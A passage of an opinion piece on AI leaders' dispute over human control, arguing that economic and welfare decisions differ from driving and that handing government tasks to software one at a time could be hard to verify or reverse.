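Amodei also complained that unnamed rivals talked about "human control and agency" without changing what they were building. He has a point, since neither Wang's statement nor Altman's specifies which decisions should stay with people. Castro suggests the leaders may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

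The self-driving car is a good example for people who favour handing decisions to algorithms, because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, crashes can be counted, and the passenger still chooses where to go. An economy is different because no statistic could show which distribution of resources is right. Even a system far more intelligent than any person would have no more right to settle that question than a brilliant investor has to take over her friend's savings.

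Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for cars and drugs but is harder to apply in a welfare office. An engineer sees deciding a claim as a task that software could complete from beginning to end, while the claimant sees the state using its power over her. Much of government consists of tasks like this, so a country could automate them one at a time without ever voting to be governed by machines. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. That could happen even if every leader in the dispute wanted people to stay in charge.

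The case for handing over decisions also depends on the word "demonstrably". Somebody has to check the demonstration, which is easier for road deaths than for an economic plan whose effects take thirty years to appear. People also need to be able to take the decisions back if the demonstration turns out to be wrong. Berber is right that giving up moral agency need not be permanent, but an office that dismissed its last caseworker ten years ago could not switch off its model and immediately start deciding claims without it.
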